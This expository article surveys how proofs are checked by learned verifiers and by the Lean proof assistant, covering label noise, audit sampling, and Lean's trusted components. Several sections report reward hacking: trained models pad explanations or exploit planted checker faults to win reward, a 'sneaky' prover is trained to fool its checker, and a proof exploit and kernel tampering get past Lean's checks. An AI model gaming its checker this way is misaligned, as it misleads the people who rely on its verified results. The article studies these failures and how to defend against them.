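The columns use different measures. LeanPRM-Bench contains 200 proofs kept out of training, and a checker gets credit for a proof only if it labels every step correctly. The Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench scores average a checker's accuracy on valid solutions with its accuracy on invalid ones, and ProcessBench combines these two accuracies in a similar way. PRMBench measures how often the checker locates the first error.

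Lean's labels gave better results than human labels on four of the five benchmarks. The exception was ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble those in PRM800K. But the two datasets differ in their texts as well as their labels, since LeanPRM contains proofs, while PRM800K contains solutions with a final answer. Nobody has yet trained a model on the same proofs with labels from a language model, so it isn't clear how much of the gain is due to Lean.

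The commercial models still score 8 to 19 points higher on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench. The small model's practical value also looks modest so far. When it chose among 16 proofs of an olympiad-level problem, it picked a correct one 35.9 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for random choice.

### Sound steps that Lean rejects

Lean can reject a mathematically sound step because of how it is coded. One proof in the original pool was meant to show that 2ᵈ − 1 divides 2ⁿ − 1 whenever *d* divides *n*. It used the fact that *x* − *y* divides *xᵐ* − *yᵐ*, but its code cited the corresponding library theorem in a form that the installed version did not accept. Lean rejected the step, and the sorting model wrongly classified the failure as a mathematical error.

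To find out how common this was, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 judge 99 proofs without seeing their labels. It disputed only one of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but it found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. In another audit it judged individual steps that Lean had rejected, 30 for each of six kinds of error:

| Kind of error, according to the sorting model | Steps judged sound |
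|---|---|
| Wrong direction of a substitution | 28 of 30 |
| Theorem misapplied | 26 of 30 |
| Other | 26 of 30 |
| Misuse of Lean's automation | 23 of 30 |
| Unjustified assumption | 13 of 30 |
| Invalid bound in an inequality | 13 of 30 |

The researchers removed all 2,373 proofs whose first error was one of the first four kinds. They kept the last two kinds, which make up about half of the remaining incorrect proofs. If the audit is right, the first rejected step is sound in over 900 of those proofs, even if the other kinds of error contain no wrong labels. But the audit relied on a single model, which may have missed real errors made by related Claude models.

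Most of the label noise consists of valid steps marked as invalid, so a surrogate trained on these labels should reject too many valid steps, and there is some evidence that it does. One version that was trained for longer flagged a step before the first real error in 158 ProcessBench solutions, then 236, then 379 as training continued. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute this mainly to stricter labels, since Lean also rejects true claims that lack a justification, but they have not tested that explanation.

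Wrong labels also distort the benchmark scores. If the audit's rate of 26 in 60 holds for LeanPRM-Bench, about 43 of its 100 incorrect proofs have a sound step labelled as their first error. A perfect judge of the mathematics would then disagree with the labels on 43 of the 200 proofs and score about 78 percent. The commercial models score between 72 and 80 percent, so the differences between their scores may have little to do with mathematical ability.

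Some of the disagreements come from labeling conventions. One 19-step proof stops before it reaches its conclusion, and its last step only introduces the letter *S* for a sum. LeanPRM labels this harmless definition as the error because it has to assign the error to some step. All four commercial models accepted every step and so missed a real omission, but even a careful reader might not have looked for it in that definition.

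### From short proofs to research papers

The small model learned from proofs with about 14 steps, and its training setup limited inputs to 8,192 tokens. OpenAI's 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem would exceed that limit. Splitting such a paper into modules might make each piece fit, but the modules would still differ from the training proofs in important ways.

LeanPRM's training data differs from research proofs in both its errors and its theorems. Research proofs often apply a real theorem where its conditions do not hold, and this fault was common in Gemini 2.5 Flash's First Proof attempts. LeanPRM removed every proof whose first error was labelled "theorem misapplied", because most of those labels were wrong. This made the data cleaner but also removed examples of that error. All the theorems came from collections already stated in Lean, whereas research papers introduce new definitions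 and rely on literature that nobody has formalized.

Mistakes in a good research proof are also subtler. In *Aletheia* (2026), Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych trained models to pick the one correct program from a list of two to five without running any of them. In the training lists, every wrong program failed more than half of its tests. These are the results of their best model, which has 14 billion parameters:

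| Test lists | Right program chosen |
|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 88% |
| Programs written by stronger models | 84% |
| Programs altered to mislead the checker | 84% |
| Wrong programs that pass 70 to 90 percent of their tests | 67% |
| Random choice | 32% |

A stronger writer made little difference as long as its wrong programs were clearly wrong. Nearly correct programs caused far more trouble, and a long proof with one gap in a late lemma is probably more like a nearly correct program than a clearly wrong one.

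A surrogate may also have learned to recognize difficult problems instead of faulty solutions. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) studied predictors that need very little compute, some of which read a model's internal activations while it judges a program. One predicted whether the verdicts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b were right. Given a right and a wrong verdict, it ranked the right one higher 83 percent of the time on the benchmark it was trained on, but only 48 percent of the time on another, which is no better than guessing.

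The same study tested predictors of whether a program is correct, after a change of programming language. The predictors ranked correct programs above incorrect ones 67 to 81 percent of the time overall, but only 58 to 64 percent when both programs were for the same problem. Much of their apparent accuracy therefore came from predicting which problems the model tends to fail, which would help little in sorting 50 proofs of the same open conjecture.

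LeanPRM's data allow a similar shortcut. About 94 percent of the proofs from one of its two main sources are correct, but only 25 percent of those from the other are. A checker that accepted every proof from the first source and rejected every proof from the second would judge 84 percent of them correctly without checking any mathematics. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed this shortcut from the training data by repeating whichever proofs were rarer in each source, correct or incorrect, until there were equal numbers of both.

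### Auditing a surrogate with a random sample

Test results may not carry over to a new batch of arguments, so it is safest to measure the surrogate on that batch. The surrogate checks every argument, and the expensive checker examines a random sample of those the surrogate accepted and another of those it rejected. The second sample is needed to estimate how many valid arguments the surrogate rejected.

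Suppose that a surrogate sorts 10,000 proofs, and experts then review 700 of them:

| | Accepted by surrogate | Rejected by surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| All proofs | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Random sample for experts | 300 | 400 |
| Valid in sample | 294 | 20 |
| Invalid in sample | 6 | 380 |
| Estimated valid in total | 1,960 | 400 |
| Estimated invalid in total | 40 | 7,600 |

The last two rows scale each sample up to its whole column. For example, 6 of 300 is 2 percent, and 2 percent of 2,000 is 40. The two error rates are then

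false-acceptance rate = 40 / (40 + 7,600) ≈ 0.5 percent

false-rejection rate = 400 / (400 + 1,960) ≈ 17 percent

Pooling the 700 reviewed proofs would give 1.6 and 6 percent instead, which is wrong because the experts reviewed 15 percent of the accepted proofs but only 5 percent of the rejected ones.

Medical researchers call this mistake verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which a scan flags 100 of 500 patients. Doctors take biopsies from 75 of the flagged patients and find cancer in 50. They also take biopsies from 40 of the other 400 and find 5 more cancers. The scan appears to have caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91 percent. Scaling up the results in each group to cover all 500 patients gives about 67 of 117, or 57 percent.

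The corrected figure depends heavily on a few missed cases. It would be 77 percent with two missed cancers among the 40 biopsies and 87 percent with one. The proof example has the same weakness. Six invalid proofs in a sample of 300 are compatible with about 15 to 86 invalid proofs among the 2,000 accepted.

### How large the sample has to be

Someone who wants to build on the accepted proofs will mostly care what share of them is invalid. If that share were 1 percent, a random sample of *n* accepted proofs would contain no invalid ones with probability 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent at *n* = 299. So if experts check a random sample of 299 and find no invalid proof, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the share is below 1 percent. Drug-safety researchers use the same calculation for side effects that never occurred in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating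 safety signals* gives it as the "rule of 3", with an upper limit of 3/*n* after *n* cases without an event.

Every invalid proof in the sample makes the required sample larger:

| Invalid proofs found | Sample needed for a limit of 1 percent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

Fixing the sample size in advance is best, since adding proofs until the result looks good would weaken the guarantee. A surrogate will pass reliably only if far fewer than 1 percent of the proofs it accepts are invalid. If 0.5 percent are invalid, a sample of 299 accepted proofs will contain no invalid ones only 22 percent of the time. At 0.1 percent, the chance is 74 percent.

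Limiting the share of *invalid proofs that the surrogate accepts* can require far more reviews. Suppose a good writer produces 10,000 proofs, and the surrogate accepts 9,000 and correctly rejects the other 1,000. A clean sample of 299 would still allow 90 invalid proofs among those accepted, or 8 percent of all the invalid proofs. Getting that share below 1 percent would take a clean sample of more than 2,000.

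Sampling can show that a surrogate is good enough to sort a pile of proofs, but showing that its verdicts on single steps can support a very long argument takes many more samples. In the retrying procedure that Liu and colleagues analyzed, guaranteeing that 90 percent of 1,000-step arguments were correct meant that at most about 1 in 9,500 accepted steps could be wrong. Confirming such a low rate would take checking about 28,500 accepted steps without finding a mistake.

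### When an old audit stops being valid

The error rates from one audit can help to interpret later batches. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use them to correct a surrogate's raw acceptance rate:

share of valid arguments = (share accepted − *FA*) / (1 − *FA* − *FR*)

Here *FA* and *FR* are the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates. In the example above, the surrogate accepted 20 percent of the proofs, so the formula gives 23.6 percent valid, which matches the 2,360 in the table. If the surrogate accepts 35 percent of the next batch, about 42 percent of that batch should be valid.

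The correction still works if the next batch contains a higher share of valid proofs, but it fails if the surrogate's error rates change, and these can differ between writers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a biology test in which the judge was hardly better than chance on one model's answers, and several correction methods ranked two models in the wrong order with high confidence. The surrogate therefore needs a new audit for each new writer, and also when a writer has trained against it, since that writer may have learned to make the mistakes the surrogate misses.

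An audit measures a surrogate's agreement with the expensive checker, so it cannot reveal that checker's own mistakes. If Lean and the sorting model were used to audit the LeanPRM surrogate, the audit would count many of the surrogate's rejections of sound steps as errors correctly found. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues discovered this problem only because they used a different checker.

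## What happens when arguments are selected or trained to pass the checker

The error rates from an audit can be badly misleading once someone selects arguments because they passed the checker, or trains the model that writes them until its arguments pass. Selection alone can leave many mistakes in the accepted arguments, even if the checker is as accurate on each argument as before. Training also changes what the model writes, and can push it towards errors the checker misses.

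### Many attempts at one problem

Suppose that a checker accepts 5 percent of invalid arguments, and that a writer makes 50 independent attempts at a problem it cannot solve. The chance that at least one wrong attempt passes is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 percent

With a false-acceptance rate of 1 percent, the chance would still be almost 40 percent. Getting it below 5 percent would take a rate of about 1 in 1,000.

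Most writers succeed occasionally. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives what happens if a system makes *N* attempts and submits a random one of those that the checker accepts. Let *a* be the chance that an attempt is both valid and accepted, and *s* the chance that it is accepted at all. Then

P(submits a valid argument) = (*a* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ)

More attempts bring the second factor close to 1, but they do nothing for the first, which is the share of accepted attempts that are valid. For a checker with 5 percent false acceptances and 10 percent false rejections, 50 attempts end like this:

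| Share of attempts that are valid | Valid argument submitted | Wrong argument submitted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 5% | practically 0 |
| 10% | 67% | 33% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 15% | 80% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 91% | 7% |

In the third row, a single attempt would have found no proof 94 percent of the time. The other 49 attempts mostly replace that result with a wrong proof.

The more attempts at a problem a checker rejects before accepting one, the more likely the accepted argument is to be wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Suppose that half of the problems are easy, with 50 percent of attempts valid, and half are hard, with 1 percent valid, and that the checker is the same as before. An argument that passes on the first attempt is wrong 14 percent of the time. This rises to 50 percent if the first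 pass comes on the fifth attempt, and to 81 percent if it comes on the tenth, because by then the problem is almost certainly a hard one.

Human graders found the same pattern in *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Among accepted answers to mathematics problems, 28 percent were wrong if the first acceptance took two attempts, 35 percent if it took three or four, and 49 percent if it took five to eight. Two language models that graded the same answers judged only 24 and 13 percent of the last group wrong.

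Shared blind spots again limit how much extra judges help. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight language models on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A third of these answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models. A single call to a randomly chosen model accepted 51 percent of them, and a majority vote over nine such calls accepted 53 percent. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same majority vote did help, cutting false acceptances by a quarter.

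The same checker can also pass a much larger share of wrong answers when a stronger model writes them. In one comparison of 17 models, basic software tests passed 1.5 percent of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, but 31 percent of those by GPT-4o.

### Random errors and errors a writer can learn

Training applies this selection thousands of times. Typically, the writer makes several attempts at a problem, the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of what happens when the checker makes mistakes. In their noise model, a valid argument earns 1 − *FR* on average and an invalid one earns *FA*, where *FR* and *FA* are the false-rejection and false-acceptance rates. The difference between the two is the useful signal:

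*J* = 1 − *FA* − *FR*

If a checker accepts 10 percent of wrong arguments and rejects 20 percent of correct ones, *J* is 0.7, and the training signal is 70 percent as strong as a perfect checker's. At *J* = 0 the writer learns nothing from the checker, and below zero training pushes it toward wrong arguments.

The model assumes that the checker's errors depend only on whether the argument is valid. The writer can then earn more reward only by being right more often, and the noise mostly slows its learning. In one of the surveyed experiments, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72 percent on MATH-500 with rewards reversed for 40 percent of the questions (*J* = 0.2), compared with 76 percent with correct rewards. The formula is a rough guide, however. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30 percent of rewards reversed, and at equal *J*, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections.

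Errors that depend on something the writer controls are more dangerous. If a checker accepts 90 percent of the invalid arguments that have some feature, and the writer includes that feature in 1 of every 1,000 invalid arguments, this adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the measured false-acceptance rate, so an audit could easily miss it. But each reward makes the feature more common. If the writer ends up using it every time, the false-acceptance rate is 90 percent, and the *J* calculated before training is no longer valid. In an arithmetic experiment with a planted fault of this kind, accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 86 percent with a fault-free checker. The model did not exploit a fault that worked only half the time.

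The first fault a writer exploits in a checker seems to be predictable. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, taught a small model to produce several kinds of worthless answer at known rates, then trained it against different checkers. They multiplied how often the model produced each kind by how often the checker accepted it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the kind with the highest product. The acceptance rate alone would have predicted the first kind in only six of those runs.

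Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a worthless answer is often the only accepted one in its group of attempts. The usual training formula reinforces an accepted answer about 3.4 times as strongly when it is the only success among eight attempts as when it is one of five successes among eight. This is a problem for research mathematics, where most attempts fail.

### How often checkers have failed

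The error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected differ enormously, and many come from models that are now old:

| Checker | Age | Kind of mistake | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that compare final answers, mathematics | 2025 study | Rejects correct answers | 7–14% |
| The same, general science | 2025 study | Rejects correct answers | 42–65% |
| Language model, MATH-500 | 2025 study | Accepts wrong answers | 34% |
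| The same | 2025 study | Rejects correct answers | 16% |
| Llama-3-70B | 2024 model | Accepts worthless answers | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2024 model | Accepts worthless answers | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 model | Accepts worthless answers | 15% |
| OpenAI o1 | 2024 model | Accepts worthless answers | 6% |

The last four rows average over answers that researchers chose to fool a judge, so they are poor evidence of how judges handle ordinary mistakes. Newer judges can be much harder to fool this way. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 2026, accepted essentially only one of the 14 kinds of worthless answer that Lyu and colleagues tried.

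Almost all the surveyed rates were measured on fixed collections of answers, but a writer in training soon produces answers unlike those. One checker that worked without reference answers accepted 32 percent of the wrong answers from a weak writer and 83 percent of those from a strong writer.

### Training against deliberately weakened checkers

It is usually hard to tell when rewards diverge from true quality, because nobody knows the true quality of each answer. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where a program can calculate that quality. A model has to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action. Each situation has ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. The program can go through all 124,416 possible situations and find every minimal set of features that settles a decision.

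The model cites features as its reasons. If *P* is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal set, and *R* is the largest share of any one minimal set that the model cites, the exact reward is

2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

with deductions for excessive length or a wrong decision. This rewards the reasoning as well as the answer. Suppose that three features settle a decision. Citing just those three earns 1. Citing eight features, including the three, gives *P* = 3/8 and *R* = 1, so the reward is only 0.55.

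Arunkumar and colleagues then weakened the checker in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each version for 150 steps. The exact checker also scored every answer, but its scores did not affect the training. Before this training, the model's true score on unseen rule sets was 0.73.

| Checker used in training | True score afterwards (each run) |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.84, 0.91 |
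| Asks only whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Asks only whether any needed feature is missing | 0.69 |
| Looks only at the decision | 0.71 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.82 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.64 |
| Cannot tell some related features apart | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Has one rule missing | 0.88, 0.84 |
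| Uses a language model to read the explanation | 0.87 |

The checker's score and the true score diverge most clearly in the second row. In the first run there, the weakened checker's score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features, which this checker could not penalize. The checker in the third row had the same weakness and gave a score of 0.974 when the true score was 0.692.

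The checker that looked only at the decision failed in a different way. It gave nearly every attempt full marks, so in 137 of the 150 training steps the model had no difference in scores to learn from. The checkers in the last three rows gave some wrong scores, but they nearly always ranked better explanations above worse ones and did little or no harm.

Before training, the researchers had measured how often each checker ranked the worse of two explanations higher, and whether its scores were too high or too low on average. At the same rate of misranking, checkers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low. The paper therefore recommends making the checker stricter when in doubt.

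That seems sensible, but strictness can also do harm. Misreading 15 percent of features lowered the true score about as much as ignoring irrelevant ones did, even though the noisy checker's scores were too low. It misread at least one of the ten features in 80 percent of explanations, so it was much noisier than "15 percent" suggests. The size of the harm is also uncertain. In ten runs with other software and models, the checker from the second row always lowered the true score relative to exact training, but only by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally. The researchers tested several possible causes of the difference, but none accounted for it.

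### Learning only from rejections

A program that fails a test is certainly wrong, but one that passes may still be wrong in a way the tests don't cover. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the model that writes the programs by making rejected attempts less likely, without directly rewarding accepted ones. The method weights each update by the share of attempts at the same problem that passed. If 4 of 16 pass, the 12 rejected attempts get a weight of one quarter. If none pass, the method makes no update, because it would have no indication of what to make more likely instead.

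In coding tests, between 20 and 67 percent of accepted programs were wrong. After training on rejections, Qwen3-4B solved 52.9 percent of problems within 16 attempts, averaged over five benchmarks, compared with 48.9 percent after ordinary training and 46.9 percent before either kind of training. But ordinary training was much better for a single attempt. On one coding benchmark, the model solved 37 percent of problems on the first try after ordinary training and 27 percent after training on rejections. Someone who trains on rejections then has to find the right program among 16, which brings back the problem of selection.

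Learning from rejections gives only limited protection against a shared blind spot. Suppose that 50 of 100 arguments are valid, 40 have errors that the checker can detect, and 10 have errors that it cannot. If training eliminates the 40 and the other two groups grow in proportion, the share of arguments with undetected errors rises from 10 to 17 percent. The method avoids rewarding those errors directly, but it cannot remove them. The benefit also shrinks if the checker detects few errors. When the models checked their own olympiad solutions, at least 95 percent of their rejections were right, but they flagged only 9 to 13 percent of the wrong solutions. In that setting, the method gained little over ordinary training for the smaller model and did slightly worse for the larger one.

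### Writing for a weaker checker

Another approach is to train the writer to produce arguments that are easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used school mathematics problems with known answers. They trained a single writer in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced a much smaller checker, and in the "sneaky" role, it earned rewards for wrong solutions that convinced the checker. After each round, they trained a new checker on solutions of both kinds.

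Over successive rounds, the sneaky writer generally needed more training to find errors that passed the checker. People given 45 seconds per solution also became better at judging the helpful writer's work, although the training had used no human judgements. However, the helpful writer solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer, a loss called the legibility tax. To avoid this loss, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves the problem-solving model unchanged and trains a second model to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form. This preserved accuracy, but nobody has yet measured how much it helps human readers.

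The original method failed when the checker was as large as the writer. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a writer can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model, though they could not rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause. If their suspicion is right, this approach is weakest when the writer and checker tend to make the same mistakes. The answer key could correct such mistakes, but an open research problem does not have one.

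### Keeping a checker out of training

A second checker that plays no part in training can reveal that the first has stopped working. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to check mathematics answers, which made it more accurate on a fixed test. They then used it to train another model to write answers. After about 450 training steps the rewards shot up, while the answers got worse according to GPT-4o, which served as a separate checker. Training with the original, less accurate checker did not produce this failure. Scores from a different type of checker, which gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

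A better training checker reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training checkers with a panel of other models on medical and scientific answers. The stronger checker agreed with the panel 92 percent of the time before training. Even so, the panel rejected 15 to 28 percent of the improvements that this checker newly credited.

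This safeguard can also fail when both checkers miss the same errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which writers trained against reasoning models learned to produce answers that also fooled the reference judge. Both scores then rise together, so comparing them doesn't reveal the problem. The separate checker also loses its independence if people repeatedly use it to choose which version of the writer to keep, because they are then selecting writers that pass it.

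Finding out whether a checker has accepted wrong answers requires information from outside the training record. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* by comparing a case in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some are wrong. If the checker gives the same verdicts in both, the writer receives the same rewards and training produces the same record, so no analysis of that record, however complete, can tell the two cases apart.

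They therefore audit some accepted answers for correctness and adjust the training to make the errors they find less likely. In their test, a small model had to replace digits in a sequence, but the checker looked only at the last two. Ordinary training produced answers that passed 99.4 percent of the time but were correct only 2.2 percent of the time. Auditing a random quarter of the accepted answers raised the share of correct answers to 95.2 percent.

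This works against shared blind spots because the audits do not come from the writer or its checker. But the task was simple and the audits were never wrong, whereas auditing a long proof might take an expert weeks. The audits also have to continue throughout training, and *No Free Checker* (2026) describes the same difficulty for robots. In the arithmetic experiment with the planted fault, using a perfectly reliable checker at every tenth step did not prevent collapse. Preventing it required using the checker at every second step, and even then the model kept producing answers with the feature that triggered the fault.

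## How a proof assistant checks millions of lines

The arithmetic experiment needed a perfectly reliable checker, and the closest that mathematics has is a proof assistant. In August 2026 Lean accepted a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and in October Axiom released a 43-million-line proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Nobody has read either proof in full. Confidence in them depends on the kernel, the small part of Lean that makes the final check, and on a few other things that could make its result wrong.

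### From instructions to a proof object

Take the theorem that if two statements P and Q both hold, then "Q and P" holds. In Lean it might look like this:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
  apply And.intro
  exact h.right
  exact h.left
```

The first line states the theorem. `Prop` marks P and Q as statements, `h` names the assumption that both hold, and the conclusion comes after the last single colon. The other three lines are instructions called tactics. The first splits the goal "Q and P" into two goals, Q and P. The second gets Q from the right half of `h`, and the third gets P from the left half.

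Lean runs the tactics and builds a proof object from them:

`fun P Q h => And.intro h.right h.left`

This is a function in the programmer's sense. Given two statements and a proof that both hold, it returns a proof of "Q and P". LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* compares a theorem to a function's signature, which lists what goes in and what comes out, and the proof to the function's body. Checking the proof then means checking that the body returns what the signature promises. The kernel does this in four steps:

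1. `h` is a proof of "P and Q", because the theorem assumes it.
2. `h.right` is therefore a proof of Q, and `h.left` is a proof of P.
3. `And.intro` turns a proof of any A and a proof of any B into a proof of "A and B". Here A is Q and B is P, so the result is a proof of "Q and P".
4. This is the conclusion that the theorem states, so the kernel accepts.

With `h.left` and `h.right` the other way round, the object would prove "P and Q", and the kernel would reject it at step 4.

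Real proofs use much more powerful tactics. One of them, `grind`, combines several kinds of automated reasoning to search for a proof, but it must also produce an ordinary proof object, according to Lean's own slides (2026). *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a course text, explains that the kernel accepts or rejects whatever proof a tactic proposes. A bug in `grind` will normally make a proof fail instead of letting a false theorem through.

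### Why length stops multiplying the risk

The Fermat proof contains 29,511 theorems. If a learned verifier had checked them instead, leaving each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the probability that all of them were right would be 0.9999²⁹⁵¹¹, or about 5 percent. Raising that probability to 99.9 percent would require an error rate of about 1 in 30 million per theorem.

The kernel's mistakes don't accumulate like this. It applies the same rules to every step, so a rule that is sound and correctly programmed is as safe at the ten-millionth step as at the first. Let *q* be the probability that something Lean relies on has a flaw and that the proof gets through because of it. Then

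P(the theorem follows from the axioms) = 1 − *q*

If *q* were, say, 1 in 1,000 (nobody knows the real figure), the result would be 99.9 percent for a proof of any length. In practice *q* grows a little with length, because a longer proof uses more of the kernel's rarely used features and gives hardware errors more time to occur. But for a kernel flaw to let a wrong proof through, an honest writer would have to happen to make an error that the flaw hides, which seems very unlikely even in millions of lines.

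If the writer searches for flaws, however, *q* depends mostly on how thorough the search is, and a false proof can be short.

The kernel also removes the limit on retrying that Liu and colleagues derived. A sound kernel accepts no wrong steps, so failed attempts only waste time. This helps explain how AI agents could write millions of lines even though they often make mistakes. On the last day of the Fermat project, for example, a Claude agent realized after another agent objected that it had approved a false lemma. If nobody had objected, agents might have wasted hours trying to prove the lemma, but Lean would have rejected their proofs.

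### What still has to be trusted

**Axioms.** An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Most of the mathematics in Lean uses three, which are roughly that two statements which imply each other are equal, that one can choose an element from any nonempty collection, and that one can treat equivalent things as equal. If Lean's logic contained a contradiction, one could prove anything in it. Earlier work showed that the logic is free of contradictions exactly if ordinary set theory with infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals" (a kind of very large infinite set) is too. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) show the stronger result that the two systems prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. The logic is probably the least likely of the trusted parts to fail.

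Even if a proof assistant's logic is sound, the kernel that implements it can have bugs. One missing check may be enough for the kernel to accept a proof of a false statement.

**Compiler, runtime and hardware.** The kernel runs as compiled code, uses a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, and needs memory that doesn't change by itself. Lean's release notes for version 4.33.1 (August 2026) described two problems. Older versions of the arithmetic library could give wrong results in rare cases, and a memory error, possible only on machines with at least 18 gigabytes free, could have led to a false proof.

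A Lean file can contain programs, including new tactics, that Lean runs while it compiles the file. A hostile program could change the kernel's memory or write a finished result file without involving the kernel. Lean can also accept the result of compiled code as part of a proof, and the proof then depends on the compiler being correct.

How much protection a reader needs depends on who wrote the proof. Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or are meant to mislead. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

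### Looking behind the check mark

People who write Lean proofs often mark gaps with the word `sorry` and fill them later. Lean issues a warning but treats the missing part as proved, so a file can compile even though its main theorem depends on a gap hundreds of files away.

The command `#print axioms` finds such gaps by listing every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. A `sorry` appears as an extra axiom, and so does trust in compiled code. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, exploits that trust. The company found a text function whose compiled version gave a different answer from its logical definition, and derived Fermat's Last Theorem from that contradiction in a few lines. Lean's editor showed the usual blue check marks. The kernel was not at fault, and the list of axioms had a fourth entry for the compiled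 code.

Code in the submitted file could tamper with this list too. The comparator, a tool from the organization that develops Lean, guards against this. It confirms that the submission proves exactly the theorem stated in a reference file from the user and uses only permitted axioms, and it replays the whole proof through the kernel. Attacks that rely on running inside the same process as the kernel then fail. According to Lean's notes (2026) on the repair, one bug from July 2026, which Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, did not affect the comparator because exploiting it required running code in that process.

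An independent kernel is a separate program that checks the same proof objects. The best known is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Another is lean4lean, which Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean. Lean's Kernel Arena, a public test site, runs such programs on valid and invalid proofs and ranks them by false acceptances, then by false rejections, then by speed.

| Check | Finds gaps and extra axioms | Resists tampering by submitted code | Can catch a kernel bug |
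|---|---|---|---|
| The file compiles | Only warns of gaps | No | No |
| Axiom listing | Yes | No | No |
| Comparator | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comparator and independent kernel | Yes | Yes | Often |

None of these checks can tell whether the statement in the reference file is the one that the paper announced.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, published in 1995, is 129 pages long and builds on decades of earlier work. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London began a project to formalize a proof, which people expected to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents formalized a proof between 7 and 17 August 2026. The agents produced about six billion tokens, or roughly 200,000 for each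 theorem in the final proof. People occasionally suggested priorities, but the only Lean code they wrote was the one-line goal.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform that stores the dependency graph. An agent could pick one theorem and prove it, assuming only the statements of the theorems it directly depends on. Pseudo-Formalization divides proofs in a similar way but has a language model check each part, while this project used Lean.

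Checking theorems separately does not show that they fit together, since two of them could each depend on the other. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems from source outside the platform the morning after the last theorem, then built them as a single project the next day. The team set the build to fail if the final theorem depended on any `sorry` or on any axiom beyond the standard three. The comparator and nanoda then also accepted the proof.

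Buzzard tried to compile the code independently but ran out of memory. According to Xena, it compiled on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory that Anthropic provided. A complete build on a machine of that size takes nearly six hours.

The theorem had been the last one missing from *Formalizing 100 Theorems*, a long-running list of famous results that people have proved in proof assistants.

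### A proof of 15,000 pages

The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. The company Axiom reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a formal version with 43.1 million lines. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that this version contains 2.05 million definitions, theorems and other declarations.

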